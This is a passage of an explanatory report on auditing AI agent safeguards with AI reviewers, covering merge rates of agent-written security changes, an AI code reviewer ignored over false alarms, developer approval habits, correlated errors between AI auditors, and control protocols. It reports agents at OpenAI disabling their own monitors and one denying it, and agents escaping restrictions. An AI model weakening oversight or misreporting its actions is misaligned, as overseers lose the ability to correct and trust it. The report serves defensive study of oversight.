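A few of the flaws resemble gaps in agents. In aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, some resource limits took effect only after the program had stored an attacker's data. On python.org, the engineers found an authorization gap and a bulk deletion that could delete more than intended. Within hours, the maintainers of aiohttp wrote and merged fixes for all eight flaws reported to them. They probably had little to debate, because a limit that takes effect too late is clearly a defect.

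A patch helps less when people disagree about what the software should do. The proposed fix for Aider's web requests was still pending more than a month after the flaw became public. A patch that adds an approval step has to specify who approves the action and what happens when that person is away, and a maintainer may want to decide both before looking at any code.

Trail of Bits found that models rate almost every problem as critical unless a project gives them guidance. The best results came from projects that document which attacks they try to prevent and how they judge severity. Trail of Bits called the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains Python encryption libraries, "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms, but gave no figure. An agent project could write a similar document that lists which actions need approval in each mode and which protections users must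 supply themselves. Maintainers would then make each decision once, and a scanner would have a written standard to apply.

Maintainers also receive security fixes written entirely by AI agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among 33,596 that five coding agents had written for popular GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the 1,130 they had decided on, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests.

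| Agent | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Most of the difference in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests comes from which agents wrote them. Codex, whose changes maintainers usually merged, wrote about 65% of all pull requests but only about 22% of the security-related ones. If maintainers had merged each agent's security changes at the same rate as its other changes, the overall merge rate for security changes would have been roughly 64%. Only the remaining difference of about three percentage points might reflect extra caution about security, and most of it comes from Claude Code and Copilot pull requests.

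Maintainers took a median of 3.9 hours over security changes and about seven minutes over other changes. They merged 54% of the changes that fixed a specific vulnerability and 65% of those that added a security feature. A new approval step could belong to either group, depending on whether its author presents it as a fix or a new feature.

The data end in the third quarter of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the rates may have changed. Siddiq and colleagues also measured only whether maintainers accepted the code, so a merged change may not have closed the gap.

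### False alarms and the tool that developers began to ignore

Developers can also stop reading reports from their own organization's tool. This happened to Open47, an AI reviewer that a single engineer built at Open Government Products (OGP), a technology team in Singapore's government. OGP had more than 80 engineers, and because it tested security annually, a flaw could go unnoticed for up to a year. In 2025, insecure code led to at least 12 incidents and near misses there, and inadequate access checks were a recurring cause.

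Open47 reviews code when a developer submits a change. According to OGP's *Open47* (2026), the first version read only the changed code. It kept reporting dangers that other parts of the program already prevented, and developers began to ignore it. One wrote, "I might have to turn it off".

The same thing would happen with the customer-deletion program. If the company had put its approval step in `run_tool` and a developer edited `chat.py` to add a new way to request a deletion, a tool that saw only the edited lines would report a missing approval. The developer would know the report was wrong, and after several such reports might dismiss a correct one.

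The engineer rebuilt Open47 to examine the whole project and check each finding against the rest of the code before reporting it. The new version found more than 30 problems in several projects from an internal hackathon. Most reviews cost about $1, and two large ones cost $6 to $8.

OGP reports that teams acknowledged the findings and fixed many of them, but it doesn't say how many. One developer accepted a finding but had not yet fixed it, replying, "good catch, will fix in a subsequent PR". OGP also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either version of the tool, so the evidence of improvement is mostly a few user comments. The tool had not yet run on live government systems, and OGP's page lists it as no longer active.

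OGP concluded that missing some problems is better than raising too many false alarms. That makes sense for a tool that interrupts developers whenever they submit code, because they can easily learn to ignore it. The rule is riskier for an audit before an agent's release, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. An organization could filter reports strictly in the everyday tool and accept more false alarms in the audit, if somebody has time to read them.

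### What users do with the safeguards they control

When a maintainer leaves a safeguard to users, the result depends on what the users do. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

| Reported practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
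| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require additional human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Use another AI tool to review code that the agent wrote | 12% |

More than a third of the developers don't report requiring approval or warnings, and four out of five don't report logging or auditing. If an agent has no built-in logging, most of these developers probably won't add it. The 12% in the last row use a second AI tool to check the code an agent produces. The survey had no question about whether they also use AI to check the agent's safeguards.

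Developers don't always consider requests carefully when an agent has to ask for approval. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as other developers (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance).

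Warning developers about the risks may not help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but it didn't make these developers careful. Those who gave their agents more autonomy also didn't report using more safeguards.

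These figures are approximate. The participants were volunteers and don't represent all developers. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, and all of them described their own habits. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey suspiciously fast.

Still, the results weaken the argument that a project can safely leave protection to its users, and they suggest that many users would welcome more protection. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that people can undo. A maintainer can meet some of that demand without interrupting anyone by adding a log or a step limit. An approval step or a more restricted workspace, however, may bring complaints like those OpenClaw received.

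## Whether AI can check the oversight of AI

Developers add safeguards because they don't fully trust AI agents, so it is odd to trust an agent to check those safeguards. Leaving the search for missing safeguards to AI is still tempting, because maintainers are short of time and many users approve an agent's actions without reading them closely.

This worry combines three objections. First, the auditor may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the software or runs inside it. If a coding agent wrote `nightly.py` without considering approval, a scanner built on a similar model may not consider it either. Second, the auditor may be unreliable, or misaligned (pursuing something other than what people want), in the same way the safeguard is supposed to catch. Third, if a second AI checks the auditor, the same questions apply to the second AI.

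### How much a second auditor helps

Suppose a company's software has 400 gaps and two auditors each miss 25% of them, or 100 gaps. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, or 25 gaps. If they miss the same gaps, the second auditor adds nothing and they still miss 100.

Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It also applies to a missed gap, since an auditor that misses one has accepted the false claim that a safeguard covers the route:

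share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each auditor misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that the misses are independent. For two equally accurate auditors, a ρ of 1 means that they miss the same gaps.

| First auditor misses | Second auditor misses | Correlation (ρ) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 6.3% |
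| 25% | 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| 25% | 15% | 0.36 | 9.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 25.0% |

The correlations come from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues with 15 models whose weights are public. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and read each judgment from the model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family, such as two versions from one developer, and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, choosing the second auditor from another family lowers the shared misses from 13.0% to 11.1%, while choosing a more accurate auditor from the same family, one that misses 15%, lowers them to 9.3%.

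The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. With one way of reading the models' judgments, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

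### How often models make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that language models make similar errors. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

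In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warned of common blind spots if people rely more on AI to oversee AI. A scanner may therefore be most likely to accept a flaw in code written by a model like itself.

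These figures can't be used in the formula above. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two auditors that miss the same gap have always given the same wrong answer, so the formula needs the rate at which they miss it together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The value of such a panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes,

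n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄),

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, it comes to about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. People also disagree about which actions need approval, however.

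Testing auditors in pairs can also make a large panel look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on slightly more than 2%. Seventeen is a small number, but no vote among auditors can recover a gap that all of them miss.

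Other evidence is more favorable to AI judges. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested whether a Claude model favors other Claude models when it rates them on a five-point scale. It reports that the Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but judges from OpenAI and Google preferred Claude models by about as much. Adjusting for how each judge used the scale left only 0.01 points of favoritism. This comparison would miss a bias that all three judges share, but the Claude judge's ratings also matched human ratings fairly closely, which makes a large shared bias less likely.

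### Reviews of planted errors

Most of these studies use quiz questions or short claims. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to a software audit. It uses 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and, in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, so both models missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

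Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors, compared with 85 for the mixed pair. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair (76 and 82 out of 145), and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and didn't check the matches by hand.

Both models did poorly on omissions. In single reviews, Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the places where Song's material lacked a needed function, while GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. Missing safeguards are also omissions, so the overall totals may overstate how well such reviews would find them.

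Some errors escape every model because none of them knows the rule that the code breaks. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) gave four AI reviewers five short functions, each of which broke a professional rule. None of the four noticed a violation of a hospital coding rule in any of five attempts. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, while Claude always stated that the swapped values were correct.

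These tests were small, and Zietsman chose the errors to test the argument. Claude caught all the textbook programming mistakes in an earlier round. The pattern still makes sense for safeguards. A different model helps if it has learned a rule that the first one hasn't, but no model can have learned a company's unpublished policy on deleting customers, so the auditor needs a copy of that policy.

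### What coding agents do with logs

If models tend to overlook the same safeguards, the code they write might show it. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 code changes by agents with 3,276 by people. In 45 of 77 repositories (58.4%), agents added, edited or removed logging in a smaller share of their changes than people did, and in 29 (37.7%) they did so in a larger share. In a typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often than people did.

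This only suggests a shared blind spot, because the study measured how agents write code and didn't ask any model to audit it. A model that omits a log while fixing a bug may find the omission when asked to look for missing logs. The agents also made smaller changes, with a median of about 1,300 lines compared with 2,800 for people, and a small change may not need a new log. Where both agents and people changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines, and in large changes the two groups were nearly equal.

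Most of these logs also help developers diagnose faults, and they may not record what an agent did. People may also write too much or too little logging. A direct test would be to remove the logging from an agent's tool calls and then ask the model that wrote the code, along with several other models, to find what is missing.

The study gives firmer evidence that asking agents in writing to add logs doesn't guarantee that they will. In 36 changes, the project's instruction file included a request for logging. Agents complied in only 3 of them, although some may never have loaded the file. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging. Ouatiti and colleagues suggest automatic checks that block code without the required logs.

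### Auditors that can edit safeguards

The concern about a misaligned auditor became more concrete in October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents did this while working on other tasks, and one later denied it. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes the tasks as routine coding work.

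The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that agents weakened oversight although their instructions didn't mention doing so. One agent, which had been told not to send messages in the workplace chat, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. It had no satisfying explanation and couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

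An auditor that repairs the gaps it finds needs permission to edit safeguards, so a similar misreading could lead it to remove one. Suppose the company tells an auditor to stop the approval step from delaying the nightly job. The auditor might queue the deletions until morning, or it might remove the call to `human_approves`. If it removes the call and then reports that approval still works, the company needs another way to discover that the call is gone.

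The simplest precaution is to let the auditor propose changes but not apply them, which the harness can enforce. An ordinary program can then flag for human review every proposal that would change an approval function, a permission file or a monitor's settings. The record of the auditor's actions should also come from the harness, because the auditor's own account may be wrong.

These precautions are sensible under either of OpenAI's explanations, but they don't protect equally well against both. An overzealous auditor can't weaken a safeguard by mistake if it can't edit anything, whereas one that tends to evade oversight could still write a false report, because that requires no special permission. The incidents involved agents writing code, so they don't show how often an agent would misreport an audit's results.

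### The case for AI review

The usual alternative is for people to review what AI produces, but Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that this no longer works. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error, and a person who skims them will often approve them because they look right and the tests pass. As agents write more code, reviewers either become a bottleneck or read less carefully. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent, available at any hour and with access to the whole project, review most changes.

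Monperrus's criticism of human review fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which most developers often approved some agent actions without close review. His evidence for the agents is weaker, because it rests on their solving more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. Each of those tasks comes with a description of the problem, whereas an auditor has to notice a missing safeguard that nobody has described. When Duarte and colleagues gave a plain agent an auditing task of this kind, it found 3 of 30 authorization flaws.

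Monperrus acknowledges that a model "may silently produce an approval" when it doesn't understand a change, and that it may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. He proposes requiring several independent agents to approve each change. Any one of them could then block it, so only the gaps that all of them miss would remain. In the earlier example, two ordinary auditors would both miss about 11% to 13% of gaps, down from 25% with one auditor. That is a worthwhile improvement, but only about two-thirds to three-quarters of what two auditors whose errors were independent would provide.

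He also keeps people in charge of changes that are high-risk or depend on requirements no agent has received. Removing an approval step would often meet both conditions, so even this strong argument for AI review leaves many decisions about safeguards to people.

### Controls that weaken over time

Monperrus mostly considers one change at a time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider what happens over months. They applied methods from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries to an imaginary AI laboratory in which agents write much of the code. They describe four ways in which controls could weaken while every part works as intended:

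- People grant more exceptions to permission rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the number of changes grows faster than the time to review them.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitors still have settings for the old one.
- Agents write a growing share of the tests and documentation, so their mistakes become part of the standard for judging later code.
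- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

An AI auditor could make the third problem worse. Suppose agents have written most of a project's tests, and none of them checks that the nightly job requires approval. An auditor that infers the project's rules from those tests will conclude that the job doesn't need approval. A list of required safeguards that only people can change would prevent this, as long as they keep it up to date.

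The analysis doesn't favor human review either. Carlucci and colleagues expect explanations to influence even careful reviewers, and they list overworked reviewers as one cause of the decline. They relied on public documents, so they haven't shown that any of the four patterns occurs in a real laboratory. They also assumed that agents don't deliberately work around controls, so their analysis is incomplete if OpenAI's agents were trying to evade monitoring.

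### A finding and a clean report

Asking a third AI to check the second leaves open who checks the third, and Kohli's results suggest that each additional model contributes less. The chain of checks ends when something other than a model's judgment determines whether a result is correct. Defenders of AI auditors can reply that this is easy to arrange, because people don't have to trust an auditor if they can check its results.

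The reply is largely right about reported gaps. If an auditor reports that the nightly job deletes customers without approval, a person can read the four files. A rule can confirm that nothing between `nightly.py` and the database calls `human_approves`. A test can run the job on a copy of the database with an invented customer and see whether the record disappears. The results of these checks don't depend on which model reported the gap or why. A false report wastes somebody's time, and people still need a policy to decide whether the job should require approval, but neither problem is specific to AI.

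None of these checks works for a clean report, meaning one that finds no gaps. One example is enough to prove a reported gap, but confirming that there are no gaps means checking every route, which repeats the audit. If a project has exactly one gap, an auditor that finds 75% of gaps will give it a clean report one time in four. That report will look the same whether the auditor had a blind spot, misread a comment or chose not to mention the gap.

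An auditor can make a clean report easier to check by listing every route it examined and the line of code where each safeguard takes effect. A person or a program can then check any entry. For the customer-deletion program, the list should have two entries, and a missing line for `nightly.py` would be easy to notice. But a list can also leave out a route or reassure people who never check it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-written safety documents may look coherent even when the people relying on them don't understand the system.

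Another partial check is to ask the auditor opposite questions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true. An auditor could likewise judge "every route to this deletion requires approval" and, separately, "some route to this deletion doesn't". Accepting both would reveal an error even if nobody knew which claim was true. In their tests of models' written answers, after adjusting for models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It can't expose an auditor that is consistently wrong, such as one that accepts the first claim and rejects the second when the second is true.

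How hard a clean report is to check also depends on the software's design. If the approval step is inside `delete_customer`, a reviewer checking a clean report on deletions mainly has to read that function and find out whether anything else can delete from the database. A cap on an agent's rounds can be even easier to verify, because a short proof covers every possible output of the model. Clean reports are hardest to check when safeguards are scattered over many routes.

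### What each check makes independent

Developers can test an auditor with planted gaps, add a model from a different family, use fixed rules, or have people check a sample. Each makes a different part of the audit independent of the auditor's judgment:

| Check | What it makes independent | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Planted gaps | The list of correct answers | Ideas about which kinds of gap exist |
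| A different model family | Some of the model's errors | Common training data, misleading comments, the lack of a policy |
| Fixed rules | The way of deciding | The assumptions of whoever wrote the rules |
| Human sampling | The judgment, and often knowledge of the policy | The list from which people draw the sample |

Planting gaps in a copy of the software measures how many an auditor misses, and running two auditors on the same copy shows how many they both miss. But the test can include only gaps that whoever plants them thinks of. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material, planted the errors and did some of the reviewing, so any kind of error it never considers would be missing from the test. Gaps from past incidents would be a better choice. The result also applies only to the model tested, so a developer has to repeat the test after an update.

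Models from different families make correlated errors, so having a second family check the first provides less independence than it might seem to. Both models also read the same files, so one false comment could mislead both. A second family might help more against a misaligned auditor, because two companies are less likely to have trained the same hidden fault into their models, but the studies of shared errors didn't test this.

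Fixed rules don't depend on any model's judgment, so a persuasive comment can't change their results. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic ways of scoring agents on 2,160 benchmark episodes. One used no AI model and checked the data recorded at the moment an agent committed to an action. It caught all 11 cases in which the agent had acted too early. But none of the four was better at judging whether agents had followed policy than assuming that they always had. A rule is dependable once somebody has defined exactly what to check, but a policy often leaves that open. Rules also lose much of their independence if the agent that writes the code can edit them.

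People can bring knowledge that no model has, such as what the company promised its customers. But they usually don't see what an AI auditor missed, because they read only what it flags. For example, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that reviews each of the agents' sessions after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that the monitor covers about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week from a similar system.

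Automatic monitoring has missed serious incidents. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that manual audits and outside researchers had found the cases in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their restrictions, and that automated detection had found none. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. People therefore need to check a random sample of what the AI auditor passed, and should judge each item before they read the auditor's explanation.

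A small sample can't establish that a clean report is correct. In the earlier example of a codebase with 400 tool calls and 20 gaps, the scanner flagged 25 calls and missed five gaps among the other 375. A person who checks 50 of those 375 calls at random has about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the five. If all 50 are safe, the 375 could still contain as many as 20 gaps, at 95% confidence. The sample also includes only calls on the scanner's list, so it won't reveal a route that the scanner never found.
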